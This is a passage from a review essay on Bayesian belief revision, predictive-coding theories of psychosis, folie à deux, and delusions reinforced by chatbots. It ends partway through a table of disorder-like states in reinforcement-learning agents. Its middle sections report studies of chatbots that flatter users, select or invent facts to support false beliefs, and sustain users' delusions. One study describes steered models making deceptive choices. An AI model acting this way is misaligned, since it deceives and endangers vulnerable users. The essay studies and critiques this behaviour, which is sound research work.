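### Belief revision in language models

A language model can change its answers through its weights or its context, and these two kinds of update can fail in opposite ways. In training, the "learning rate" is the size of the steps by which the weights change. Developers usually set it in advance, often on a schedule that reduces it over time, rather than basing it on how quickly the facts change. Suppose 900 training documents name a former champion and 100 name the new one, with nothing to indicate their dates. Ordinary training pushes the model towards a probability of 0.9 for the old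 name. A learner that knew the order of the documents and expected champions to change would favour the more recent documents.

A single document can change a model's answer within a conversation, but the change usually disappears in a new conversation without that document. A model that readily accepts a correction and repeats the old mistake the next day may therefore have updated normally within the context, without any change to its weights. A person who did the same would seem to have forgotten the correction or never believed it.

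A model's updates within a context can be compared with those that probability theory prescribes. Suppose one of two rules is in force, each piece of feedback is right 80 per cent of the time, and the model is 97 per cent sure of the first rule. If the rule in force never changes, one contrary result should reduce the model's confidence to 89 per cent, and it should take three in a row to make the second rule more likely. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rule switches before each turn, the first contrary result should reduce confidence to 64 per cent and the next to 28 per cent, so two are enough to make the second rule more likely.

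Researchers could give a language model the symbol game from Griffin's study as text, varying how noisy and how changeable the earlier turns were. A model that responded to volatility would switch sooner after frequent reversals, and one that responded to noise would switch later after unreliable feedback. Psychologists have to infer both belief and choice temperature from a person's choices, but researchers can read an open model's probabilities directly and set its sampling temperature themselves. They could then fit the same filter to the model and to people to see whether the same parameters explain both.

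Existing experiments with language models address only parts of this question. Models that gave the habitual answer to Hu and colleagues' car-wash question may have failed to draw a conclusion from the evidence, without being overconfident in the old belief. Neither that study nor Ranjan and colleagues' source-memory experiment, which included feedback, fitted a learning rate or a volatility parameter, so neither provides an estimate to compare with those from patients.

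Giving way to a user's objection is sometimes correct, so judging it requires a standard too. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure of an answer and the user says, without giving a reason, that it is wrong. If users object to 80 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones, the model's confidence should fall to 69 per cent, and it should keep its answer. Repeating the objection adds almost no evidence, because it comes from the same person with the same knowledge. A model that counted the repetition as new evidence would make the same error as in circular inference, and it would give up the answer because its confidence would fall to 36 per cent.

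A good experiment would therefore include objections to both right and wrong answers, and would vary the user's reliability, the reason the user gives and the number of times the objection is repeated. If a high learning rate explains why a model changes its answers, the model should respond more to good evidence than to bad, whereas a model that had simply learned to agree with users would change its answers in response to both.

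### Too much weight on expectations, or too little

Psychiatric theories disagree about whether people with psychosis give too much weight to sensory evidence or to prior beliefs. *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* (Harding, Wolpe and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard explanation of delusions, in which sensory evidence has too much precision relative to prior beliefs. Coincidences then seem significant, and the person looks for a new belief to explain them. The usual explanation of hallucinations is that prior beliefs have too much weight. *A computational account of the development and evolution of psychotic symptoms* (Powers, Angelos and colleagues, 2024) tries to combine the two explanations. Alotaibi (2026), in *Predictive coding in psychopathology*, and Crippen review the disagreement.

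| Source | Delusions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Harding and colleagues | Weak priors, then a false first guess that nothing corrects | Not modelled |
| Griffin and colleagues, summarising the field | Prediction errors weighted too heavily at first | Predictions weighted too heavily |
| Powers, Angelos and colleagues | Noisy input causes them, and strong priors then add conviction | Strong priors that compensate for noisy input |
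| Alotaibi | An attempt to explain noisy experience, which overly strong priors may make rigid | Expectations outweigh the senses |

Crippen finds a third proposal in this literature, that priors in psychosis are too imprecise. On this view, people who only weakly expect silence more easily mistake their own thoughts for someone else's voice. Strong and weak priors can therefore both explain hearing the same voice, depending on what the prior is about.

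The dispute goes back at least to *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*, the 2013 paper by Adams and colleagues with the birdsong simulation. Harding and colleagues cite it among accounts in which sensory evidence has too much precision relative to priors, but its simulated hallucination required sensory evidence to have too little precision. The 2013 paper therefore did not give later researchers a single abnormality that they could all test.

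A single gain cannot be both too high and too low for the same belief at the same time, so to keep both explanations, the theory needs to specify where or when each applies.

### Different levels of the hierarchy

One reply is that the brain can give too much weight to errors at one level and too much to priors at another. The two-level example with a sound and its cause showed that this is mathematically possible. Low-level errors could create a need for explanation, and a precise higher-level belief could meet that need and then resist correction.

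Researchers could test this reply by measuring the weighting at two levels in the same people. It predicts that the two levels will be abnormal in opposite directions, and that each symptom will track the abnormality the theory assigns to it. It would fail if both levels were abnormal in the same direction, or if the same measure tracked the severity of delusions and hallucinations equally well. But theorists have to name the levels beforehand, and their accounts differ. Alotaibi places the main disturbance in psychosis at higher levels and suggests that sensory changes may be compensation, while Powers, Angelos and colleagues start from noise in the sensory input.

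Harding and colleagues doubt that the appeal to levels is enough, because it does not explain why a long search for meaning suddenly ends in certainty or why the new belief then persists. They propose adding a shortcut called amortised inference, in which the brain learns to go straight from an input to a likely explanation without working it out each time. Variational autoencoders use the same shortcut. Slower inference would normally correct a bad first guess, but when priors are weak, the guess may go uncorrected.

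Someone who makes a mistake during a talk might take a colleague's smile as gloating. The interpretation fits the smile well enough that no large error remains, so the brain learns to make the same guess next time. With repetition, the suspicion becomes immediate and hard to escape, even if the slower process works normally. Harding and colleagues predict that people with delusions will show a larger increase in signals running up the cortical hierarchy after learning, or when an experimenter disrupts the downward signals. The proposal is still conceptual, and they have not simulated a delusion with it.

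### Different stages of illness

Powers, Angelos and colleagues propose that the two abnormalities arise at different times. In their account, overexcitable cortex first sends noise up the hierarchy. The brain treats this noise as prediction errors and forms false beliefs to explain it. Later, the brain learns that its input is unreliable and relies more on its priors, which leads to hallucinations and makes the false beliefs more convincing.

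Suppose the variance of the noise rises to 9 while the brain still assumes it is 1. If the prior also has a variance of 1, the gain is one half, so meaningless fluctuations greatly alter the belief. Once the brain learns the true variance, the gain falls to one tenth, which makes a false belief formed earlier much harder for new input to correct.

The account would fail if a longitudinal study found strong priors before any sign of noisy input or excessive learning. Powers, Angelos and colleagues point to Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who lose their sight see complex images but have no delusions. They attribute this to input that is weak but not noisy. They also cite evidence that psychedelic drugs, which seem to add noise, worsen symptoms early in schizophrenia, while patients in later stages need higher doses to feel the same effects.

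In Griffin's study, patients with persistent illness still switched more than healthy people, which does not fit a general shift from flexible to rigid beliefs. This is weak evidence against the account, because the study compared different people instead of following the same ones, and a shift in perception might not affect betting. But defenders of the account now have to say which beliefs should become rigid.

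### More than one generative model

*Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* (2020) gives a third answer. As in the explanation of agency that Rossetti and colleagues favoured, strong beliefs about causes compensate for weak predictions of one's own actions. Here, the predictions and beliefs belong to separate generative models, an egocentric one for the results of a person's own actions and an allocentric one that compares all the possible causes of an event, including the person. The brain combines the two models according to their reliability.

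If this is right, people whose brains do least to cancel the sound of their own speech should have the strongest priors about outside causes, and improving this cancellation should weaken those priors. The explanation would lose support if cancellation and the strength of the priors were unrelated, or if strong priors appeared before the egocentric predictions weakened. It also does not obviously explain the blocking results, because deciding whether mushrooms cause an allergy does not involve telling one's own actions apart from outside events. Excessive learning about the mushrooms would need another cause.

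### One mechanism or a shared vocabulary

A theorist can choose among several levels, stages and models, and so can find precision settings that fit almost any result. Lao-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that the framework becomes hard to refute if researchers infer precision only from the symptoms it is supposed to explain. They suggest more independent measures, including pupil size, estimates of connections between brain areas, and mismatch negativity, a brain response to an unexpected sound.

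Alotaibi shows why one of these measures may not be enough. Mismatch negativity is reliably weaker in schizophrenia, and many researchers interpret this as a weaker prediction error, which should mean less learning. But the size of the response does not reliably predict how well patients learn. The response may reflect an early comparison of sounds that has little effect on patients' beliefs.

Alotaibi gives four findings that would make a predictive coding explanation less convincing:

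- Brain signals that supposedly represent prediction errors do not predict how much people update their beliefs when a task is volatile.
- Beliefs stay the same after a clear and lasting change in the environment.
- Supposed brain markers of precision do not vary with uncertainty.
- Simpler or more testable models, such as those from reinforcement learning, consistently explain the same data.

Alotaibi already reports examples of the first and third conditions. Anxious people had strong error signals without matching changes in belief, and a brain rhythm that many researchers link to precision did not always follow uncertainty. Alotaibi treats these as problems for particular claims about the brain, not for the general idea of Bayesian inference. That is reasonable, but it means that wrong predictions from specific versions of the idea don't count against the idea itself. The second condition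 is difficult to apply to delusions, because the theory explains a belief that does not change as the result of an overly precise prior. Such a belief would count against the theory only if a separate measurement had shown that the prior was imprecise.

The word "precision" also covers different quantities in different models. Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues use it for the learning rate, the influence of a second cue and the rate of forgetting. These affect behaviour in different ways and are not necessarily the same mechanism. A lasting prediction error is also not always a fault. Crippen argues that someone who has survived violence may expect harm and take precautions against it. The expected harm then keeps failing to occur, perhaps because of those precautions. A high estimate of volatility could also be accurate for a person whose life has been unstable, even if it is wrong for a card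 game.

A stricter test would estimate the weights from a person's behaviour in one task and use them to predict that person's behaviour in another, before anyone looked at the symptoms. The card game and the allergy task are suitable because the same 452 people did both. If the weights fitted to one task did not predict learning in the other, "precision" would refer to several unrelated quantities.

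## False beliefs shared between two people, or between a person and a chatbot

Two people who live closely together sometimes have the same delusion. One of them, the primary, usually has a psychotic illness already. The other, the secondary, adopts the belief without independent evidence and often gives it up once the two separate. The French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret described this in 1877 as folie à deux, "madness of two", and diagnostic manuals have since called it shared psychotic disorder or induced delusional disorder. It is rare, and *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference* (Beasley, 2026) puts its prevalence at about 0.006 per cent of the general population and 1.5 per cent of psychiatric inpatients. The recognised risk factors are social isolation, a primary with an independent psychosis, and a secondary who is suggestible or dependent.

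Theories of a single brain have trouble explaining why the secondary, the person who adopts the other's delusion, comes to believe it. The secondary's perception and learning may be normal, so the explanation has to include both people. Since 2025, researchers have applied similar ideas to people whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots.

### Two people as one system

Beasley treats each person as an active inference agent with three sources of information: prior beliefs, the senses and the partner. If all three are Gaussian, the belief that minimises free energy is an average weighted by precision,

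$$\text{belief}=\frac{\pi_p\,m+\pi_s\,s+\pi_c\,q}{\pi_p+\pi_s+\pi_c},$$

where $m$ is the prior mean, $s$ is what the outside world indicates, $q$ is the partner's belief and $\pi_c$ is the precision assigned to the partner.

Suppose 0 means that the neighbours are harmless and 10 that they are plotting. The secondary's prior belief is 0, the evidence from their senses also indicates 0, and the primary believes 10. With precisions of 1 for the prior, 4 for the senses and 1 for the partner, the secondary's belief is 1.7. If isolation cuts the precision of the senses to 0.5, the belief rises to 4.0. If the secondary also comes to rely more on the partner, with a precision of 4, the belief reaches 7.3. Beasley calls this shift "dyadic precision migration" and regards it as a rational response to poor information.

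To describe both people at once, Beasley uses the difference between their beliefs, $\delta=q_1-q_2$. The model writes the pair's free energy as a power series in $\delta$ and keeps the first few terms. After rescaling, the difference $x$ changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=r\,x-x^3+h .$$

Here $r$ increases with the strength of the partners' influence on each other and decreases with the precision of outside information, while $h$ measures how one-sided the influence is. Mathematicians call the pattern of solutions a cusp catastrophe. The pair has one stable state when $r$ is negative but can have two when $r$ is positive, in which case the state it ends up in depends on its history.

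With $r=1.5$, for example, two stable states exist when $h$ is between −0.71 and 0.71. A pair in the lower state stays there until $h$ rises to 0.71, when that state disappears and the pair jumps to the upper one. If $h$ then falls back to 0.3, the pair remains in the upper state, at about 1.3. Beasley uses these properties to explain why folie à deux begins abruptly and outlasts its trigger.

The model also predicts that the secondary will recover quickly after separation if the partner changed only what the secondary currently infers, and slowly if long exposure changed the secondary's priors. Two people who each have an independent psychosis should not recover through separation alone. Beasley would count the theory as refuted if secondaries with only changed inferences consistently recovered more slowly than those with changed priors, or if people with independent psychoses recovered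 on separation.

### Problems with the tipping point

Beasley acknowledges that the cusp does not depend on free energy. Almost any system with a tipping point and some asymmetry reduces to the same equation near the tipping point. Active inference contributes the interpretation of $r$ and $h$, so observing an abrupt onset in patients would not favour active inference over other theories of mutual influence.

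A more serious problem is that the definition of $x$ conflicts with how the simulations use it. Beasley defines $x$ as a difference between two people's beliefs, with zero meaning that the beliefs are identical. When stronger influence makes $r$ positive, zero stops being stable and the pair moves to a state where $x$ is not zero, which by this definition means their beliefs have diverged. Yet in the simulations, a pair counts as locked into a shared delusion when the size of $x$ exceeds 0.40. Even a difference of zero could not identify a shared delusion, because two people who agree that the neighbours are harmless also have a difference of zero.

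The weighted average gives the opposite result. Suppose each person assigns precision $p$ to their own information and $\kappa$ to the partner, and that their own information points to 10 and 0. The difference between them settles at

$$\delta=\frac{10\,p}{p+2\kappa}.$$

With $p=1$, the gap between the two agents' beliefs is 10 when they ignore each other, 3.3 when $\kappa=1$ and 1.0 when $\kappa=4.5$. Their beliefs converge smoothly as $\kappa$ increases, with no tipping point. The tipping point in Beasley's equation comes from the fourth-power term in the series, which the paper assumes rather than derives from the agents' updates.

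One could repair the model by defining $x$ as the distance between the pair's average belief and what outside evidence supports, so that a non-zero value would mean a shared error. But this would require deriving a new equation for $x$, including the effect of one-sided influence. Beasley mentions an earlier simulation by Friston and colleagues in which conversing active inference agents converged on a shared fantasy. Analysing agents like those directly would show whether their equations produce a tipping point.

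The simulations varied the strength of influence, $K$, and the precision of outside information, $E$, from 0 to 1. Between 17.8 and 23.4 per cent of the settings produced the locked state, depending on the form of the influence and the noise. Beasley thinks the narrow range of settings explains why the disorder is rare. In the simpler version, $r=K-1.55E$. Without noise, $x$ settles at $\sqrt r$, so it meets the criterion of 0.40 when $r$ exceeds 0.16. The settings that meet it form a triangle with an area of $0.84^2/(2\times1.55)$, or 23 per cent, which is almost exactly the simulated result. If Beasley had chosen a coefficient of 1 instead of 1.55, the share would have been 35 per cent, and with 3 it would have been 12 per cent.

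Beasley acknowledges that the range depends on such choices. The figures also measure the share of settings, not of people. Even the lowest is about 3,000 times Beasley's prevalence figure, so real pairs would have to fall in this region very rarely for the disorder to be as rare as it is. These runs also left out $h$, although one-sided influence is typical of the disorder.

The predicted recovery times are testable, but they do not follow from the equation. Separation sets $K$ to zero, which makes $r$ negative and leaves only the state at zero. Predicting slow recovery requires another assumption about learning, which many other theories could also make. Beasley also suggests judging how deeply the secondary's beliefs have changed partly by whether they persist after separation. That would make the prediction circular, so researchers would need a measure taken before separation, such as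 how long the two had been close.

### When agreement is not evidence

Chatbot sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) trace it partly to training in which people rate a model's answers. Raters tend to like answers that support what they already think, so the model learns to give them. Dohnány and colleagues propose that the user's belief and the chatbot's replies then strengthen each other.

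Suppose someone gives an idea odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1. A chatbot agrees with it five times, and the person treats each agreement as evidence that doubles the odds. The odds rise to 32 to 9, a probability of 0.78. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, its replies should leave the probability at 0.1.

Most chatbots do not agree with everything. Suppose a chatbot echoes the user 60 per cent of the time and otherwise judges the idea independently, favouring it with probability two thirds if it is true and one third if it is false. The chatbot will agree with a true idea 87 per cent of the time and a false one 73 per cent of the time. Five agreements should then raise the probability that the idea is true from 0.1 to only 0.20. The increase should be smaller still if the chatbot is repeating one judgement five times.

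In the theory of circular inference, the same double counting happens within a single brain, but here the person counts a belief again when a second party repeats it back. In predictive processing terms, the person assigns too much precision to the chatbot's replies.

### Users who reason correctly from a false assumption

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated such conversations. The user starts at even odds on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each of 100 rounds has four steps:

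1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer as often as they currently believe it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each of which points to the truth with probability 0.6.
3. With probability $\pi$ (here a rate of sycophancy), the chatbot reports whatever best supports the stated opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the facts at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' theorem, assuming that the chatbot is always impartial.

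Each report multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in favour of either the true or the false answer. The user therefore becomes 99 per cent sure of the false answer after hearing twelve more reports for it than for the true one. Chandra and colleagues define this as a catastrophic spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations at each rate of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common when it was sycophantic 10 per cent of the time, and occurred in half of conversations when it was always sycophantic. A chatbot that invented facts at random caused fewer spirals, so the harm did not come from false statements alone.

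Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts helped but did not solve the problem. If each fact has a 40 per cent chance of supporting a false opinion, at least one of two facts will support it 64 per cent of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can therefore usually find a true fact that supports the false opinion, whereas an impartial one would report such a fact 40 per cent of the time.

Chandra and colleagues also gave the user a correct model of the chatbot's strategy and let them infer how sycophantic it was. Spirals became much rarer, and they declined as the sycophancy rate rose above about 0.6, because constant agreement was easy to detect. At rates from 0.1 to 0.5, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot restricted to true facts misled these informed users more than one that invented facts, perhaps because selecting facts left fewer statistical traces.

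The result is less surprising than the paper's title suggests. When a user whose assumptions are correct is 99 per cent sure, they can be wrong at most 1 per cent of the time. Spirals therefore cannot occur in more than about one conversation in 99, averaged over the chatbots that such a user considers possible. The far higher rates, up to one half, require a user who calculates perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, and so misjudges its reliability.

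Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a similar result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. In their analysis, the user picks a hypothesis according to their current beliefs, and the chatbot produces examples that would be expected if that hypothesis were true. The user takes these examples as a fair sample of the world. Averaged over many users, belief in each hypothesis does not change, but individual users become more and more certain without learning anything about the world. If everyone starts by giving an idea a probability of 0.1, about one in ten will eventually be almost sure of it and the rest almost sure of something else.

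In a test of this, 557 people had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave participants further examples. Every version of the chatbot except the default had instructions about how to behave.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
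|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

With a fifth version, told to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8 per cent of people found the rule. The comparison between the default chatbot and the random examples matters most, because it shows that a chatbot's ordinary behaviour can suppress discovery without any instruction to flatter. More people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating (16 per cent, against 2 per cent of those whose examples fitted their guess), which makes the confidence figures less certain. Batista and Griffiths also note that a number puzzle has low stakes. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism in healthy people over a few minutes, and none of them developed a delusion.

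### A tipping point in one person's conviction

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the user's conviction as a quantity that changes continuously. Let $L$ be the log-odds of the delusional view, so that 0 means undecided. If the user has no initial leaning,

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=a\,L-2r\sinh L .$$

In this equation, $r$ is the rate at which the user would switch between the two views without a chatbot, and the second term pulls the user back towards indecision. The gain $a$ is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much flattery sways the user. Conviction fades if $a$ is less than $2r$, but if $a$ is greater, indecision becomes unstable and the user moves towards one view or the other.

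With $r=0.5$, the threshold is 1. At $a=2$, the user settles at a probability of 0.90 for the delusional view, or 0.10 if they leaned the other way. Outside evidence adds a constant push against the delusion. A push of 0.5 lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.87, but once the push exceeds about 0.90, the delusional state disappears and the probability drops below 0.1. The model thus gives a reason why moderate evidence might barely change the user's belief, while somewhat stronger evidence might reverse it. A chatbot that selects sources to suit the user increases the gain, even if those sources are true.

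Unlike Beasley's difference, $L$ is the conviction itself, so a positive value means that the user favours the delusional view. But Ghosh and colleagues also choose the form of their equation and do not fit it to any conversations. They describe a user below the threshold as a rational Bayesian, but in their equation such a user drifts back to even odds without receiving any evidence. That would be rational only if the truth could keep changing.

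### Why people treat a chatbot as someone

The models don't explain why anyone would give a chatbot's agreement so much weight. Macrine (2026) proposes an explanation from active inference, the "Embodied Hijack" hypothesis. Throughout human evolution, fluent and responsive conversation came only from living people with bodies to maintain, so the brain learned to treat it as evidence of a mind. Chatbots now provide the same signals without a body, and people still attribute intentions to them even when they know that chatbots have none.

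The hypothesis predicts that these attributions will follow the system's signals, whatever the user believes about it. If an experimenter varied how fluently and promptly a system replies, and separately varied what participants hear about how it works, only the first should affect the attributions. Macrine calls this pattern unique to the framework, but the older idea of an automatic agency detector that misfires would also predict it, since an automatic response can persist despite what someone knows, as a visual illusion does after they have measured the lines. The pattern is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the brain's response is optimal. An optimal system would use the knowledge that nobody is there, so the theory has to add that this knowledge does not reach the level where the inference occurs.

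People may believe a chatbot because it seems intelligent rather than because it seems to have a mind. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which users' belief changes depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on how conscious they thought it was. People also trust calculators and encyclopedias without thinking they have minds. But many of the delusions in donated chat logs are about the chatbot's own sentience, and in those cases believing that it has a mind is part of the delusion.

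### What chat logs show

Dohnány and colleagues illustrated their proposed loop with 300 conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. No people took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the simulation shows only that this model can sustain such a loop.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from real conversations between 19 people and chatbots. They found the participants through media contacts and a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them. A language model classified 15.3 per cent of the users' messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

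The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones, and how quickly the effect faded. A model with influence in both directions predicted the messages better than one in which chatbots had no effect on users. Users affected chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots' effect on users was weaker but lasted longer. The largest average influence was that of chatbots on themselves. Averaged on the log-odds scale, a chatbot's earlier delusional messages tripled the odds of another, while the other influences multiplied the odds by 1.3 to 1.5. The chatbots' influence on themselves varied widely, multiplying the odds by less than 1.7 for just over half of their messages and by more than 7 for about a quarter.

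Sycophancy may therefore lead a chatbot to endorse a delusion, and consistency with its own earlier output may keep it doing so. Mehta and colleagues suggest testing whether chatbots can recover after a bad answer, as well as whether they avoid giving one. However, the model that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike than the messages were. A topic that lasts for many turns could also be mistaken for self-influence. And even if a chatbot's messages help predict the user's next message, that does not prove they caused it, since a third factor, such as a developing manic episode, could drive both.

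### How many patients, out of how many

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent, whose notes described chatbot use that worsened a psychosis. Of these, 17 (61 per cent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 per cent of 17 patients with psychosis who used AI for ordinary purposes and 29 per cent of 28 patients whose delusions featured AI but who had no recorded chatbot use.

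The 61 per cent is a share of the cases, so it does not measure how many first-episode patients are affected. A person having a first episode was also not necessarily well before it. Of the 28 people, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only three. Clinicians may also ask about recent habits more often when a psychosis is new, which would inflate the first-episode share. The true number of cases could be much higher than 28, because the search could find only cases that someone had written down.

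A Danish study used a similar method. According to PsyPost, it searched for mentions of chatbots and found 181 notes on 126 patients. The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients, including 11 whose delusions had worsened. The search found only patients whose chatbot use a clinician thought worth recording, so 38 out of 126 is not the risk for all patients who use chatbots.

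OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of its active users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 490,000 people if ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, the figure Dohnány and colleagues gave in 2025. Bergson and colleagues say their own figure converges with OpenAI's, but theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, not of users in one week. OpenAI's figure also includes people who would have been psychotic or manic without a chatbot.

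### Association and cause

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, compares heavy chatbot use to the many showers one patient takes when manic. The showers are an early sign of the episode and do not cause it. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Sarma adds that chatbots might also worsen an episode or bring it forward, but he thinks they are unlikely to trigger psychosis in people with no underlying vulnerability. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) provisionally propose that vulnerability, the way a person uses a chatbot, and the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements combine to contribute to delusional ideas.

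Published cases often leave all these possibilities open. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot while his psychosis was responding poorly to medication. His illness clearly came first, but the chatbot could have hindered his recovery. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on the episode.

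Because deliberately provoking delusions would be unethical, developers could instead release a less sycophantic model to randomly chosen users first, then compare them with the remaining users for signs of psychosis. Users of the new model should have fewer lasting delusions if chatbots worsen them, but the two groups should be similar if heavy use is only a symptom. In Bergson's study, 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, but they cannot substitute for this experiment because chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of the problem were growing at the same time.

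### The person's error and the machine's

Users and chatbots can both mistake something they helped to produce for independent evidence. A user does this by counting a chatbot's echo of their belief as support for it, and a chatbot does it by treating its own earlier endorsement of the belief as a reason to endorse it again. One could measure the mistake in both by comparing the change in the belief's log-odds with the change that the new information warrants. *BASIL* (2025) makes this comparison for language models, separating sycophantic shifts towards a user's opinion from reasonable responses to what the user has told them. It found sycophantic shifts in several models, and training that rewarded Bayesian updating reduced them.

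A chatbot's initial agreement with the user can be a different kind of failure. The sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation has no belief about vaccines. It selects what to report, and the user decides how much weight to give the report. Ghosh and colleagues' equation multiplies the chatbot's echoing by the user's trust, so removing either one breaks the loop. A precision fault could explain the user's trust, but the chatbot's echoing requires only a reward for agreement.

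Researchers could find out which failure a real chatbot has by letting it agree with a user's delusion, then measuring the probability it assigns to the same claim when a third person asks about it within that conversation. If the probability has risen, the chatbot has updated on poor evidence, as the user did. If it is still low, the chatbot is saying what the user wants to hear, and correcting how it weighs evidence would not stop it from agreeing.

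In folie à deux, the primary usually has the delusion first and passes it on. The chatbot does not fit this role in Dohnány and colleagues' account, where the idea starts with the user and the chatbot then takes it up and confirms it. After separation, a chatbot without memory across conversations loses the shared belief as soon as a new conversation begins, while the person may keep it for months.

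## Disorder-like states induced in artificial agents

Whisper's invented sentences and chatbots' sycophancy arose by accident, and researchers later compared them with symptoms. Other researchers deliberately induce states resembling depression, anxiety or disorganised speech in artificial agents, then study how these states develop and what reverses them. Most of this work does not use predictive processing, and some of it offers rival explanations of why symptoms persist.

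### Symptoms that sustain one another

According to the network theory of psychopathology, a mental disorder is a set of symptoms that cause one another. Criticism might make someone feel guilty. The guilt lowers their mood, the low mood brings hopelessness, and the hopelessness makes the guilt worse. The loop can continue after the criticism has stopped.

A simple equation shows when such a loop lasts. Let $x_t$ be the average strength of the symptoms at step $t$, and $w$ the strength of the links between them:

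$$x_{t+1}=\tanh(w\,x_t),$$

where the function $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the symptoms start at 1 and $w$ is 0.8, they fade to 0.07 after ten steps. If $w$ is 1.5, they settle at 0.86 and stay there. The equation contains no prediction error and no precision.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, looked for such loops in twelve open models. They chose six symptoms of depression, such as guilt and low self-esteem, and six opposing symptoms of mania, such as lack of remorse and grandiosity. They trained a small network on sentences written by language models to find the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to each symptom. This let them measure how active a symptom was, or strengthen it by adding its direction to the activity, much as in concept injection.

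In each of the main experiment's 50 rounds, a model answered 30 questions about itself, including whether it tended to feel guilty when accused. For each question, it saw the other 29 with its answers from the previous round, but not its earlier answer to that question. During the first 25 rounds, the researchers strengthened one symptom while the model answered the four questions most closely related to that symptom. They then stopped intervening.

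Strengthening one depressive symptom activated others, and the same was true of manic symptoms. Activation spread less between the two groups than within them. Many symptoms stayed active after the intervention ended. Symptoms spread and persisted more in larger models. Strengthening a symptom also changed decisions in simulated conversations and a resource game. For example, a model with more negativity bias made fewer helpful choices and more aggressive and deceptive ones.

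The gloomy tone may have persisted into the thirtieth answer simply because it was consistent with the 29 gloomy answers the model had read. After round 25, the researchers were no longer altering the model's activity, and they had never changed its weights, so all that remained of the intervention was the text of the previous answers. The instructions also told the model that it was "capable of subjective experience" and asked it to describe that experience.

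Lee and colleagues accept that pattern matching plays a part, but argue that a preference for consistency cannot explain how models responded when asked to answer normally after reading a set of earlier answers. The models complied less well when those answers expressed several symptoms than when they expressed one, even though the total activation was similar. Lee and colleagues reason that answers with a single symptom are more consistent, so a preference for consistency should have had the opposite effect.

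However, a speaker who is sad, guilty and pessimistic may be a more coherent character than one who brings guilt into every subject. The two sets of answers also had different origins. Those with several symptoms came from rounds 25 and 50 of the main experiment, while those with one symptom came from a single round in which the researchers steered every answer.

According to the network theory, weakening the links between symptoms should end such a state, whereas under predictive processing it should be enough to lower the precision of the belief that keeps the symptoms going. Lee and colleagues changed the strength of symptoms but not the links between them or the precision of any belief, so their results do not favour either theory.

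### Seven disorders in one kind of agent

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to reach goals in small grid worlds and gave them seven disorder-like states, each controlled by its own parameter. Six of the parameters change the agent's reward, and the seventh changes the weight given to later rewards.

For anxiety, the agent loses reward when dangers are in view. If $c$ is the fraction of dangers out of view and $r$ is the ordinary reward, the agent receives

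$$r' = r - w\,(1-c).$$

With $w=0.3$ and half the dangers in view, the agent loses 0.15 at every step. The parameter for mania instead penalises the agent when dangers are out of view.

| State | Effect of the parameter | Measure | Without it | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Penalty when dangers are in view | Choice of a valuable goal near danger | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Mania | Penalty when dangers are out of view | Death rate | 0.00 | 0.70 |
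| Compulsive checking | Shrinking bonus for each return to a checkpoint | Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Depression | Cost for each forward move | Share of actions that move forward | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Impulsivity | Less value for later rewards | Choice of a smaller, nearer reward | 0.46 | 0.94 |
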